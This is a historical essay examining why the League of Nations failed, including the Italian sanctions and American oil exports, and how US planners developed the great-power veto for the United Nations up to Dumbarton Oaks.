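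Senators such as Wesley Jones also assumed in their proposals that the United States would have a vote. Only the last of Lodge's fourteen reservations dealt with voting. It objected to the British Empire's several votes, and under it the United States would not be bound by a finding on a dispute with another member if that member, or any part of its empire, had voted. The reservation's supporters worried at least as much about other countries' votes as about their own.

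Elsewhere in the same note, van der Merwe and Hadshar explain more accurately that Republicans thought the League would infringe American sovereignty and entangle the country abroad. Those objections concerned what members promised on joining.

### Too many vetoes and too little obligation

Critics of the League often blame the unanimity rule for its failure to act. The 1923 vote supports them, since one small state stopped a resolution that all the principal powers wanted. The drafters had also extended the power to block action beyond the Council's regular members. Article 4 entitled any member whose interests were specially affected to sit on the Council while it discussed the matter, and the League's guide confirms that such a state could vote. A small state could therefore sit on the Council when its own dispute came up under Article 11, and might be able to veto action on it.

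Manchuria shows a separate weakness, because the report the Assembly adopted over Japan's opposition in 1933 did not oblige any member to help China drive the Japanese out. A new Japanese offensive was under way as Hymans spoke. When the League's committee on the crisis discussed arms exports soon afterwards, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia thought it was too early to discuss them. Britain stopped licensing new arms exports to China and Japan but let existing contracts go ahead. TIME reported that the Chinese legation in London protested because an embargo on both countries would help Japan, which was already much better armed.

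Five years later Japan was outside the League and could not vote. It was now fighting a much larger war in China, and the League of Nations (1938) accepted that Article 16 applied. But the League described members as "entitled" to adopt the article's measures individually, although under the Covenant they "undertake immediately" to impose an embargo. It also conceded that the co-operation needed for joint action was not yet assured. The members had made an automatic obligation optional, though no veto had forced them to.

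Article 10 was no more effective. James calls it "virtually a dead letter", because no government felt bound to spend lives and money defending another state's borders. The senators of 1919 had good reason to take the text seriously, and could not have known that the duty that did so much to keep the United States out would bind the League's members so little.

Lawyers still disagree about how much of this to attribute to the Covenant's design. White points out in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security* that the Council could only recommend military action, and that Britain and the United States had rejected a French proposal for an international army. But he also argues that the Covenant's wording was loose enough for members to have built a working system of collective security if they had chosen to. The sanctions on Italy in 1935 give that view some support. Council members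 found that Italy had violated the Covenant by invading Ethiopia, and Italy's permanent seat did not prevent the sanctions. They were too weak to stop the conquest, and members lifted them in July 1936.

The two faults needed different remedies. Taking the veto away from most states would have dealt with Persia's objection in 1923, but would not have strengthened the report on Manchuria ten years later. Making the Council's decisions binding would have given that report more force, but it would also have given every member a stronger reason to want a veto, since a member that lost a vote could then have been required to impose an embargo or supply troops.

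Japan's departure suggests that a great power may want to block criticism even when it carries no penalty. It is better evidence for the veto argument than the Senate's refusal, because Japan left directly after losing a vote in which its opposition did not count. But it is not conclusive, because other states left for different reasons. Germany gave notice in October 1933 after a quarrel over disarmament, not after a defeat in the Council. Brazil, an elected member of the Council, could already block decisions but gave notice in 1926 because the League would not make its seat permanent.

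## What American absence cost the League

### How an outside market weakens an embargo

When a large economy stays outside an embargo, its merchants can take over the trade that the embargoing states have given up, so the target pays more for a time but carries on. In *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, an economic study of the League's most ambitious embargo, Ristuccia adds that each participant has a reason to cheat, since scarcity lets it charge the target a high price. A country outside the agreement has the same incentive and breaks no promise by selling.

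League members saw early that American absence weakened sanctions. In March 1925 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, explained why Britain would not accept the Geneva Protocol, which would have added to members' duties to apply them. He said, in a speech preserved by Papers Past, that economic sanctions might have been a weapon of incalculable power, but that the existence of powerful economies outside the League had changed this. Canada rejected the Protocol partly because sanctions would be hard to enforce without the United States, especially for a country next door to it, according to its reply, held by the National Library of New Zealand. James quotes Walters, a former League official, who asked what aggressor would fear the League's sanctions "when the world's greatest markets were open to him".

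A naval blockade could have closed those markets, but the British navy would have had to enforce most of it, which meant stopping American ships. Stanley Baldwin, the leader of the Conservative Party, told a Glasgow audience in November 1934 that he would never sanction an armed blockade of any country until he knew what the United States would do. The Taranaki Daily News' *Efforts for Peace* (1934) reported that he also thought collective security impracticable without Germany and Japan, which had both given notice that they would leave the League. Baldwin became prime minister the following June, four months before Italy went to war.

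### The sanctions on Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, on 3 October 1935. Eight days later the League ruled that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* gives the vote as fifty to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining. Italy could not block the sanctions that followed, because Article 16 required no vote.

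A committee of 52 states then drew up the sanctions. By 31 October, according to Papers Past's *Nations and Sanctions*, 50 states had agreed to stop selling arms to Italy, 47 to cut off loans and credit, and 46 to stop buying Italian goods. Under the official text in the Irish Statute Book, governments were also to lift any restrictions on arms for Ethiopia, so the League openly took the victim's side.

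The remaining sanction banned the sale of certain war materials to Italy. Britain had wanted members to sell Italy nothing, but TIME's *The League Sanctions* reported that other states blocked this and adopted a French proposal for a list of "key products". The list was surprisingly short and included mules. Because of the problem of outside suppliers, the committee limited it to materials that came mainly from League members, which left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel.

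Within these limits the sanctions had a large effect on trade. According to Hansard (1936), the record of the British Parliament, British imports from Italy fell by 96 per cent, from £666,730 in January 1935 to £24,133 a year later. British exports to Italy fell by 95 per cent, from £994,320 to £53,214. The Times, in a leading article summarised by Papers Past, thought the sanctions were working better than expected and would eventually leave Italy without the foreign currency to buy oil and other essentials. But the Italian army entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the trade sanctions took effect.

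### Why the League left oil out

Ristuccia notes that the British cabinet approved an oil embargo in principle on 9 October 1935. On 2 November the League's committee discussed adding oil, coal, pig iron and steel to the embargo list but put off the decision, and in January it dropped the proposal as unlikely to work.

Experts appointed by the League studied oil on its own in February 1936. They concluded that an embargo by every country would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. An embargo by League members alone could also work if the United States limited its sales to their normal level before 1935. Without that limit, a members' embargo would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy. Withholding members' tankers had the same weakness, since Italy could hire American and German ones.

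In 1934 the United States had supplied only 6.6 per cent of Italy's petrol imports, according to Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*. The danger was that American companies would sell far more once other suppliers stopped, and their sales were already rising. Hansard's *Italy and Abyssinia* gives American exports of crude oil and liquid petroleum products to Italy, in barrels:

| Month | 1934 | 1935 |
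|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 |
| October | 21,486 | 501,776 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 |
| December | 75,674 | 990,485 |
| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 |

American oil sales to Italy were seven times as high as in the same months of 1934. Sales to Italian Africa, from which Italy had launched the invasion, rose from 44 barrels to 221,643. At roughly seven barrels to the tonne, the December shipments to Italy came to about 140,000 tonnes. The League's experts estimated that Italian forces used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month in the theatre of war, so the December shipments equalled about five to seven months of that use. American exports to Italy reached 1,058,856 barrels in February 1936, according to Hansard, then fell in March to 170,655, still more than double the monthly average for late 1934.

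The prospect of an embargo made this trade more attractive. Italian wholesale prices for oil products rose by about 41 per cent between June and November 1935, according to Ristuccia's figures. Felice Guarneri, the Italian trade minister, recalled that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had promised to keep supplying it even if the League imposed an embargo.

### Roosevelt's neutrality policy

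Congress passed a Neutrality Act in August 1935 to keep the country out of foreign wars. When Italy invaded Ethiopia, President Franklin Roosevelt used the act to ban arms sales to both sides, and warned that Americans who did any other business with them did so at their own risk. Both steps came before the League's sanctions, as ibiblio's *Italian Conquest of Ethiopia*, an American official account, notes. But the ban treated the victim and the aggressor alike, and it did not cover oil.

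Roosevelt's secretary of state, Cordell Hull, tried to discourage the oil trade but had no legal power to stop it. On 15 November, in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1935), Hull named oil, copper, trucks, tractors and scrap metal as essential war materials and called the growing trade in them "directly contrary to the policy of this Government". The Italian ambassador complained that limiting this trade would be an "unfriendly act". Exporters mostly ignored government warnings. Papers Past's *Warning Ignored* reported in early November that New Orleans and other ports on the Gulf of Mexico were busier than they had been for years, and that the Commerce Department planned only to compile reports on the trade.

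In early 1936 Congress considered a bill that would have let the president hold exports of war materials to normal levels. The American ambassador in Rome, Breckinridge Long, reported in *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Secretary of State* (1936) that Italy's Foreign Office was pleased by signs that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would not extend the embargo to general trade. Congress instead renewed the 1935 law, with amendments, for another year. Roosevelt could only appeal again to what he called exporters' "high moral duty" to keep such sales near their peacetime level.

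The League and the United States each waited for the other to embargo oil, and neither went first. In a dispatch published by ibiblio, an American envoy doubted that League members would impose an embargo unless they felt that American supplies would not replace theirs. He or she thought that they would feel morally obliged to follow if the United States cut its shipments. The Manchester Guardian argued that the League should go first, because an embargo would strengthen the Americans who did not want their country to supply an unjust war.

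### Whether an oil embargo would have stopped the war

Walters believed that the Italians, who were fighting with planes, tanks and trucks, would have had "no choice but to retreat" without oil. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia within a week, although the source is the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter.

Ristuccia tested the idea with a statistical model of Italian demand for crude oil. The result depended almost entirely on what the United States counted as a normal peacetime supply. If it had sold Italy about 2,000 tonnes of crude a month, the average from 1930 to October 1935, Italian industrial output would have fallen by 80 per cent from March 1936. If it had sold about 11,400 tonnes, the highest monthly figure before the war, Italy could have largely maintained output by making oil more expensive relative to labour. The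 model is only a rough guide to the effect of a full oil embargo because it leaves out refined products, which made up more than half of American oil exports to Italy in February 1936.

Even a strict limit on oil might have come too late for Ethiopia. The League's experts estimated that Italy held at least 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil and oil products by December 1935. That would have supplied the forces in Ethiopia for nearly two years or more if the government had given them priority over industry. Ristuccia therefore thinks that Italy had enough men and supplies to win unless other states took military action. This makes Mussolini's "within a week" claim implausible, though the threat of industrial collapse at home might still have made him negotiate.

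Germany, like the United States, supplied Italy from outside the sanctions. It sold Italy about 4.7 million tonnes of coal between November 1935 and June 1936. American membership would not have stopped these deliveries, and Ristuccia calculates that Italian industry could have survived a League embargo on coal as long as they continued.

### Choices made in London and Paris

Britain controlled the Suez Canal, a more powerful weapon against Italy than oil. Italian troops and supplies reached East Africa through the canal, and the British Admiralty believed that closing it to Italian ships would by itself defeat Italy. Ristuccia quotes the historian E. M. Robertson, who found that the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French premier, Pierre Laval, ruled this out because it might lead to war. They also feared that Mussolini's fall would bring communists to power in Italy. Closing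 the canal to Italian ships would not have required Britain to stop American trade, although a British government sure of American support might have been less afraid of fighting Italy.

Both governments also wanted Italy's help against Germany. In early December 1935, while the oil proposal was pending, Hoare and Laval agreed on a plan to end the war by giving Italy control of large parts of Ethiopia. *The Hoare-Laval Plan*, a study published by Cambridge University Press, says the plan "placed a premium on Fascist aggression". French newspapers revealed it within days, and public outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign. Anthony Eden, who replaced Hoare, proposed an oil embargo again on 2 March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland five days later, which gave France a further reason not to alienate Italy.

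Historians disagree about how harshly to judge this record. In *A History of Europe*, H. A. L. Fisher (1938) called the United States' absence "the gravest blow of all" to the early League because sanctions needed American agreement. Walters gave weight to both causes. Despite the remark about open markets, he concluded that the powers had "sacrificed the League to Mussolini", according to the National Library of New Zealand's *The League That Failed*, a 1953 review of his book. Ristuccia likewise blames the League's failure largely on British and French ambiguity, but finds that an oil embargo depended on the United States. Ristuccia believes that London and Paris could have persuaded Washington to join one, but presents this as a personal opinion.

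Smith's *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936* defends the British more than most accounts do. Using cabinet and Foreign Office papers opened in 1967, Smith argues that Britain consciously, if reluctantly, took the lead against Italy, and that the League would probably not have imposed sanctions otherwise. That is a fair point about the autumn of 1935, but it does not excuse the British foreign secretary for negotiating away Ethiopian territory two months later.

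### American cooperation from outside

The United States worked with the League during the Manchurian crisis. In October 1931 its consul in Geneva, Prentiss Gilbert, sat with the Council during discussions of Manchuria, despite Japan's attempt to exclude the Americans. An American general, Frank McCoy, served on the Lytton Commission, which the League sent to investigate the Japanese occupation. In January 1932 Secretary of State Henry Stimson announced that the United States would not recognise any change that Japan brought about by force, and the League Assembly adopted a similar position in March. American diplomacy over Manchuria was therefore no weaker than that of the League's leading members. President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions against Japan, but League members did not impose any either.

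*League of Nations*, a recent book from Cambridge University Press, goes further. It argues that the League's real purpose was to give a few powers control over the world's resources, weapons and people, and it counts the United States among the "main showrunners". That last claim is hard to reconcile with Hull's behaviour. In a telegram of 9 October, *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at Geneva* (1935), he asked his diplomats to let the League know discreetly that it should not invite the United States onto a sanctions committee. He wanted the country "to follow our course independently".

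Besides weakening sanctions, American absence hindered the League in Latin America. The Covenant recognised the Monroe Doctrine without defining it, and with no American delegate on the Council, members could not discuss what the doctrine covered. According to an article in the Virginia Quarterly Review, fear of a conflict with the United States paralysed the Council, which stayed out of a territorial dispute that Peru and Bolivia brought to it in 1920 and 1921. The League was bolder in the 1930s, when it handled a war between Bolivia and Paraguay and helped to settle a border conflict between Colombia and Peru.

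### When the other great powers belonged

Several other great powers were also outside the League for long periods:

| Great power | Joined | Gave notice | Membership ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | January 1920 | Never | April 1946, when the League dissolved |
| France | January 1920 | Never effectively | April 1946, when the League dissolved |
| Italy | January 1920 | December 1937 | December 1939 |
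| Japan | January 1920 | March 1933 | March 1935 |
| Germany | September 1926 | October 1933 | October 1935 |
| Soviet Union | September 1934 | Never | December 1939, by expulsion |
| United States | Never | | |

From September 1934 to March 1935 every great power except the United States was formally a member, but Japan and Germany were already withdrawing. The League of Nations dates the end of German membership to 21 October 1935, less than three weeks after Italy invaded Ethiopia and four weeks before the trade sanctions began. Germany could therefore sell coal to Italy without breaking the Covenant.

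The departures of Germany, Japan and Italy make it difficult to isolate the effect of American absence. The League most needed to restrain these three states, and they left or stopped cooperating as they began to challenge the peace settlement. Their absence was partly a result of the League's troubles. American absence came first and had separate causes, so it is more likely to have been an original weakness. But even with the United States as a member, the League would have faced three hostile great powers by the late 1930s.

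### What an American member would have done

An American delegate could not have vetoed the embargo on Italy, but the United States could still have refused to take part, as Austria and Hungary did while remaining members. An American veto would have mattered more if the Council had wanted to recommend military action, but Britain and France had no intention of proposing it.

Opinion in Congress suggests that the United States might well have refused. In January 1935 the Senate had refused even to join the World Court. Congress passed the Neutrality Act that August and declined to restrict the oil trade the following winter. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that in December 1935 Hull told the Italian ambassador that an independent policy satisfied both the peace movement and the administration's "bitterest critics", and avoided "terrific controversies"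 like those over the League in 1920. A president who feared that cooperating with a sanctions committee would revive that argument would have found leading one politically damaging.

But this assumes that membership would have left Congress and public opinion unchanged. By 1935 the United States would have belonged to the League for fifteen years. The Covenant would have required an embargo, and Congress might long before have passed a law allowing the president to impose one. Roosevelt and Hull wanted to restrict the oil trade in 1935 but lacked the power, so such a law could have changed what they did. In 1925 Chamberlain would also have lost one of his arguments against stronger sanctions, and Baldwin would at least have had an American delegate to ask about a blockade.

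With the United States as a member, the League might therefore have imposed an effective oil embargo. American absence largely explains why members hesitated over oil, but it explains much less of the decision to keep the Suez Canal open and almost none of the Hoare–Laval plan. In March 1936 the League Council found that Germany had broken its treaty obligations by sending troops into the Rhineland, but League members did not attempt an embargo. The evidence better supports the claim that American absence weakened the League than the stronger claim that it made the League's failure inevitable.

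## How Roosevelt's planners arrived at a great-power veto

Franklin Roosevelt was the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 1920, a few months after the Senate's last vote on the treaty. He campaigned for American membership in the League and lost the election. According to James, he kept his distance from the League when he ran successfully for president in 1932 and 1936.

Three of Roosevelt's officials did most of the planning for a new international organisation. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, wanted a single world body and took charge of winning over the Senate. Sumner Welles, Hull's deputy, was closer to Roosevelt and often went to him directly. Leo Pasvolsky worked for both and did much of the drafting. Van der Merwe and Hadshar quote a description of Pasvolsky as the "foremost author" of the UN Charter.

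### Planning for a league without the United States

Pasvolsky began work on a postwar body in 1939, and the State Department formed its first planning committee at the start of 1940. The committee assumed that the United States would stay out of any new league. Wertheim (2019) reports in *Instrumental Internationalism* that Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, thought American membership was "probably impossible". The members instead sketched a European organisation with its own air force and a council that could act without unanimity.

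Germany's conquest of western Europe ended the committee in the summer of 1940. Much of the planning then passed to the Council on Foreign Relations, which worked for the State Department until the United States entered the war. Through most of 1941 its experts wanted an exclusive partnership with Britain, because nothing else seemed able to assemble overwhelming force. Roosevelt agreed. In August 1941 he met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, to draw up the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of war aims. Churchill proposed endorsing an "effective international organization", but Roosevelt struck out the phrase. Welles recorded him as saying that nothing could be more futile than bringing back a body like the League Assembly.

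The Atlantic Charter disappointed Congress and the public. The Council on Foreign Relations group warned the State Department that even sincere people might see something imperialistic in two countries policing the seas. Arthur Sweetser, an American who had worked in the League's secretariat, added that an alliance would provoke rival alliances. By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the experts were discussing a world organisation again, after two years of dismissing the idea.

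### The Four Policemen and the State Department's council

Roosevelt took longer to persuade. His own scheme, the Four Policemen, made the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China responsible for keeping the peace. After talking with Roosevelt in May 1942, Norman Davis, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, was convinced that Roosevelt had more or less decided that these four alone must control the settlement.

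The Four Policemen had no voting rule and did not need one, since the four allies would act jointly only if all of them agreed. Roosevelt still spoke in these terms on the radio on 24 December 1943, when he said that no aggressor could start another world war as long as the four "stick together". James thinks listeners could reasonably have inferred that each would have a veto.

The State Department's new Advisory Committee, led by Welles, first met on 12 February 1942. On 7 March, after hardly any discussion of what a world organisation would look like, Welles told the committee's political group to assume that there would be one. The group worked out the main features at a meeting three weeks later. Wertheim traces the outline of the Security Council to that meeting and identifies three aims behind it: to create a police force directed by the great powers, to make small countries feel included,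 and to preserve American freedom of action and secure the Senate's eventual approval.

Under their outline, the four great powers would make the decisions. Four or five smaller states, each representing a region, would take turns on the council without the veto that the League had given them. Welles called this "a sop for the smaller states".

A special subcommittee began to write a constitution in July 1942. It met 45 times in nine months, by van der Merwe and Hadshar's count, and had a draft ready in March 1943. Its members discarded the automatic obligations in Articles 10 and 16 of the Covenant. The historian James Shotwell had spent much of the interwar period looking for a definition of aggression, so that states could promise in advance to punish it, but he now argued that identifying an aggressor was a political decision for a political body. The draft obliged every member to put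 forces and facilities at the great powers' disposal, but let those powers decide when to act.

An American veto in the League could not have removed the obligations that the Covenant placed directly on members. In the new design, the duty to act would follow from a decision of the council, so a state that could block the decision could also avoid the duty. This removed the main American objection of 1919, although, in Wertheim's account, the planners did it to give the great powers a free hand, not to answer Lodge's reservations.

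Welles persuaded Roosevelt to accept a universal organisation in a two-hour meeting in January 1943 by showing him that it need not weaken great-power control. In March, Roosevelt proposed such an organisation to Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary. All members would attend a meeting about once a year, where the small countries would "blow off steam", but the four powers would make the important decisions.

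### The drafts of summer 1943

The voting rule became explicit that summer. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the President*, Welles sent Roosevelt papers that included a draft protocol for a provisional council of eleven members. The four powers had a seat each, and regional groups of states filled the other seven. Decisions needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present, including all four powers. With everyone present that meant eight votes, so any one of the four could block a decision, but passing one also took the votes of four regional members. A great power that did not want to block a decision could announce before the vote that it would abstain.

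The same papers contained a draft declaration for the four governments to sign, which recognised the need for a general international organisation. The foreign ministers' conference in Moscow adopted that passage with little change on 30 October 1943. The Moscow Declaration based the organisation on the "sovereign equality of all peace-loving states", a principle that is hard to reconcile with a veto for only four of them.

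The great powers were less willing to share control of their own troops than of the organisation's force. The American draft barred the four powers from using troops in other countries after the war without "joint consultation and agreement", which would have given each a veto over the others' interventions. The ministers weakened this clause, and the final text required only consultation.

*Masquerade Peace* (Campbell, 1973) treats Hull's idealistic programme at Moscow and Roosevelt's pragmatism as opposite poles of one policy. Many Americans hailed the Moscow declaration as a victory for Wilson's ideas. By then Hull was directing the planning alone, because a personal scandal had forced Welles to resign in August.

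### What Congress asked for

Both houses of Congress endorsed an international organisation that autumn. On 21 September the House of Representatives voted 360 to 29 for a resolution by William Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat, in favour of "appropriate international machinery" to keep the peace. The Senate followed on 5 November, voting 85 to 5 for a resolution named after Tom Connally of Texas, the chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee.

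*Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States*, which Connally (1943) put before the Senate on 25 October, called for an "international authority with power to prevent aggression". The United States would join it through "its constitutional processes". When news of the Moscow Declaration arrived during the debate, senators added its promise of a general international organisation. They also added a reminder that any treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

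Neither of the two 1943 resolutions mentioned a veto. The senators' conditions concerned who could commit the United States, as did much of Lodge's programme in 1919. The resolutions therefore do not support Van der Merwe and Hadshar's statement that Congress made clear it required a veto. If senators demanded one, they did so less formally.

### The plan of 29 December 1943

On 21 December, just after returning from meetings with Churchill and Stalin, Roosevelt asked Hull for the State Department's latest ideas. Pasvolsky's group had a paper ready two days later, and Hull sent it to Roosevelt on the 29th. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943) proposed an Executive Council, a General Assembly and a court. The four great powers would sit on the council indefinitely, alongside elected members.

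Its voting rules had three tiers, and the planners left the highest of them undecided:

| Decision | Votes needed | Could one great power block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Simple majority | No |
| Investigating a dispute or recommending a settlement | Two-thirds | No |
| Imposing a settlement, identifying an aggressor, or taking enforcement action (first option) | Two-thirds, including all four great powers | Yes, except in its own dispute |
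| The same decisions (second option) | Two-thirds, including three of the four great powers | No |

This plan included a veto for the four powers only in its first option, though Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe it as already containing one. Hull told Roosevelt that the drafters had not reached "definitive conclusions" on several crucial questions, including the veto.

The second option also offered three ways to treat a great power that did not vote with the majority. If Britain, the Soviet Union and China had voted to blockade Spain and the United States had voted against, one version would have required the United States to take part. Another would have excused it for voting no, but not if it had abstained. The last would have excused it in either case. The plan still forbade an excused power to obstruct the others.

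Two of these versions would have protected American freedom of action without a veto. The United States could have refused to fight while the other three went ahead. People who argue from American absence usually overlook this possibility and treat a veto as the only protection. But the sanctions on Italy had shown eight years earlier that a country that opts out can weaken sanctions by continuing to trade with the target. The planners did not define obstruction, so it is unclear whether American companies could have kept selling oil to a country under embargo.

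The abstention rule applied to every tier, so the Executive Council would not count the vote of any member "directly involved" in a dispute. If Britain had quarrelled with Egypt, the other members could have imposed terms and enforced them over British objections. They could have done the same to the United States. James notes that Welles had likewise said earlier in 1943 that no power, "great or small", could have the right to veto action against its own aggression.

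Roosevelt gave the plan his general approval on 3 February 1944, writing "OK FDR" on it. He had watched the Senate reject membership in the League, yet at that point he was willing to send senators a treaty under which other states could act against the United States without an American vote.

### Hull and the eight senators

Hull began showing senators the State Department's plans in late April 1944, before opening talks with other governments. He met a group of eight: four Democrats, three Republicans and Robert La Follette, a Progressive from Wisconsin. He had reason to be careful. *The Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, a wartime survey of its members, counted 15 Democrats among the 23, only eight of them all-out supporters of the administration. The committee's Republicans included Hiram Johnson of California, an irreconcilable in 1919.

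In his memoirs, published in 1948, Hull recalled telling the eight that the veto was in the plan mainly for the sake of the United States, and that their government would not stay in the organisation for a day without it. This is the most direct evidence that an American planner considered the veto a condition of American membership.

Other evidence from 1944 supports Hull's account. This matters because memoirs can simplify the past, and by 1948 his readers associated the veto with the Soviet Union, which had used it repeatedly. Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, the most influential Republican in the group, wrote in his diary that he was surprised and impressed by how carefully Hull guarded the American veto. That October, a State Department memorandum recommended requiring great-power unanimity for enforcement. One of the benefits it listed was an express American right to prevent any use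 of US forces without US consent.

Vandenberg's surprise also suggests that Hull was not giving in to a demand. The department's drafts had included a great-power veto since at least the previous summer. Hull seems to have anticipated that senators would want one and then used it to reassure them.

Hull's reassurance left the senators with the impression that the United States would have a blanket veto, but the December plan Roosevelt had approved denied the veto to any party to a dispute. This strengthened the position of officials who wanted to drop this abstention rule. The proposals that the American government circulated that summer left open how a great power should vote in its own dispute, and this question became the main quarrel with the Soviet Union.

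The group had other worries that a veto did not settle. Vandenberg thought Congress might let the president use force within the Western Hemisphere without asking first, but he did not see how the country could enter another world-wide war without congressional consent. Borah had raised much the same problem with Wilson in 1919. Vandenberg was also unwilling to endorse an organisation before he knew what kind of peace it would have to uphold.

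Hull did not get a formal endorsement, but he felt encouraged enough to announce at the end of May that he was ready to talk to other governments. *Organisation For Security* (1944), an editorial in New Zealand's *The Press*, observed that such informal talks would bind nobody. It added that America's way to its place in the world "runs through Washington" and now looked clearer.

### The British view

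British officials came to favor great-power unanimity by drawing on a different precedent. Gladwyn Jebb led the Foreign Office's planning from the early 1940s, and his first full scheme, in 1942, was known as the Four-Power Plan. His main partner was Charles Webster, a historian of nineteenth-century diplomacy, who wrote case studies of earlier international agreements. In the Concert of Europe after 1815, the leading states had met about thirty times to settle urgent questions among themselves. Someone who started from that precedent would see agreement among the great powers as the normal basis of order, regardless of what the Senate had done in 1920.

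A British paper of July 1943, which Welles passed on to Roosevelt, proposed a commission to supervise Europe after the war. A steering committee of Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and perhaps France would direct the commission, and its decisions would have to be unanimous. Churchill wanted regional councils for Europe, the Western Hemisphere and the Far East, with a world council above them. The State Department's committees rejected that structure because they thought regional bodies should grow out of a world organisation.

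According to James, by August 1944 the British reportedly favoured a veto for permanent members combined with an abstention rule. This was close to the first option in Hull's plan, and Britain would have given up its veto in disputes about its own empire.

American absence from the League did influence how the British behaved. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, relying on a 2020 study by Ehrhardt, report that British officials repeatedly let Washington take the credit for joint work because they thought this would keep American opinion on the organisation's side. The lesson they had drawn from 1920 was more about authorship and publicity than about voting.

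### Where each lesson came from

The planners' decisions answered different failures, and American absence was behind only some of them:

| Decision | Failure it mainly answered |
|---|---|
| Win the Senate's consent early | American absence |
| Keep the organisation apart from the peace treaty | American absence |
| Give the great powers control of force | The League's weakness against aggressors |
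| Reduce the number of states able to block | The League's unanimity rule |
| Keep a veto for the United States | American fear of unwanted commitments, and the wish for a free hand |

The evidence is clearest for the planners' efforts to secure American consent early. In March 1942 Benjamin Cohen, a lawyer close to Roosevelt, warned the State Department's planners that American opinion might not support their programme if they delayed. Welles agreed that delay could give the public time to "veer away". The congressional resolutions and Hull's meetings with the eight senators followed the same reasoning. So did the decision to set up the organisation before the war ended, which Wilson had not had the chance to do.

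Pasvolsky's memorandum on the British paper of July 1943 gives the reasons for separating the organisation from the peace treaty. A State Department subcommittee thought the American public would react badly if the country took on long-term commitments "under the guise of making a settlement with the enemy". The memorandum does not mention the Treaty of Versailles, but the Covenant had reached the Senate as part of that settlement with Germany. Vandenberg's hesitation in 1944 shows that separation also had a drawback, since senators had to judge the organisation without knowing the borders it would defend.

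The planners wanted the great powers to control the use of force because of the experience of the 1930s. They thought the League had relied on public opinion to restrain aggressors, and that only armed states willing to act could do so. Hull's plan gave the four powers indefinite seats because of their "exceptional responsibilities" for security, and assumed that each would keep adequate forces and be willing to use them. It never presented the seats as an inducement to join.

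The planners wanted fewer vetoes so that the council could act, and this aim, too, was independent of America's absence from the League. In 1940 they dropped the unanimity rule from a proposed European body that they did not expect the United States to join, so they cannot have done so to attract it.

American absence from the League was certainly part of the reason for the American veto, since the aims of March 1942 paired freedom of action with Senate approval, and Hull paired them again in 1944. But the League had offered a veto too, so the lesson the planners could have drawn from the Senate's rejection of the League was to avoid automatic obligations.

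### Wertheim's alternative

Wertheim rejects the usual starting point and begins with a decision by American officials and experts, in 1940 and 1941, that their country should be the world's leading military power after the war. In his account, they saw no use for a world organisation at first, but adopted the idea in 1942 because they feared that the public would not support an open alliance of great powers. A universal body would make American leadership look like the fulfilment of earlier hopes for peace, and would reassure the Soviet Union and other states that might resent Anglo-American control.

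This explains several decisions that the idea of planners applying lessons from 1920 does not. Roosevelt struck international organisation out of the Atlantic Charter, which a president mainly concerned with repairing Wilson's failure would hardly have done. The planners gave small states seats but little power, and they decided to have an organisation before they discussed what it would do.

Wertheim's account also shows that the argument for great-power vetoes assumes an existing world body that must offer its strongest members enough to make them join. No such body existed in 1943. American officials were writing the rules themselves, and neither Stalin nor Churchill had favoured a universal organisation until Roosevelt pressed for one. The American veto was therefore less a concession to a reluctant power than a right the United States government reserved for itself.

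Wertheim is less persuasive when he writes that the planners saw the organisation as "in no way constraining" American power. The plan that Roosevelt approved in February 1944 would have stopped the United States from voting in its own disputes, and one option would have let the other three powers outvote it on the use of force. The plan also obliged members to take legal disputes to the court and accept its rulings, although Wertheim says the planners meant to subordinate courts to great-power politics. He concentrates on the years up to 1943 and gives little weight to the later negotiations over the veto, so his article is more informative about why the planners wanted an organisation than about how they settled its voting rule.

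The older account explains the voting rule better, because it makes sense of Hull's efforts to show senators that no council could send American troops to war without American consent. The two accounts also share a good deal of evidence. Wertheim finds that the planners raised the danger of public opposition at almost every meeting, even though polls showed support for an organisation "with teeth". Isaiah Bowman, a geographer in the State Department group, said in March 1942 that "our very biggest problem may be at home". But Bowman and his colleagues feared a general retreat from world affairs, as in the 1920s, and the remedy they discussed most in 1942 was setting up the organisation quickly, while the war still held the public's attention.

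## What the veto bought in 1945

In August 1944 the great powers began drafting a joint plan for the United Nations, and their leaders all wanted a veto over the use of force. They disagreed about whether a great power should keep its veto in a dispute in which it was involved. Hull's planners had left this question open, and the governments took ten months to settle it.

### The deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

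The talks took place at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to negotiate alongside China. The Americans and British therefore met the Soviet delegation until 28 September and then the Chinese.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, demanded a veto on everything except procedure, even in a permanent member's own dispute and even on whether the Council could consider that dispute. The British wanted to bar any party to a dispute from voting on it. Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation and replaced Hull as secretary of state that November, reported on 21 September that the delegation took much the same position as the British (*Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt*).

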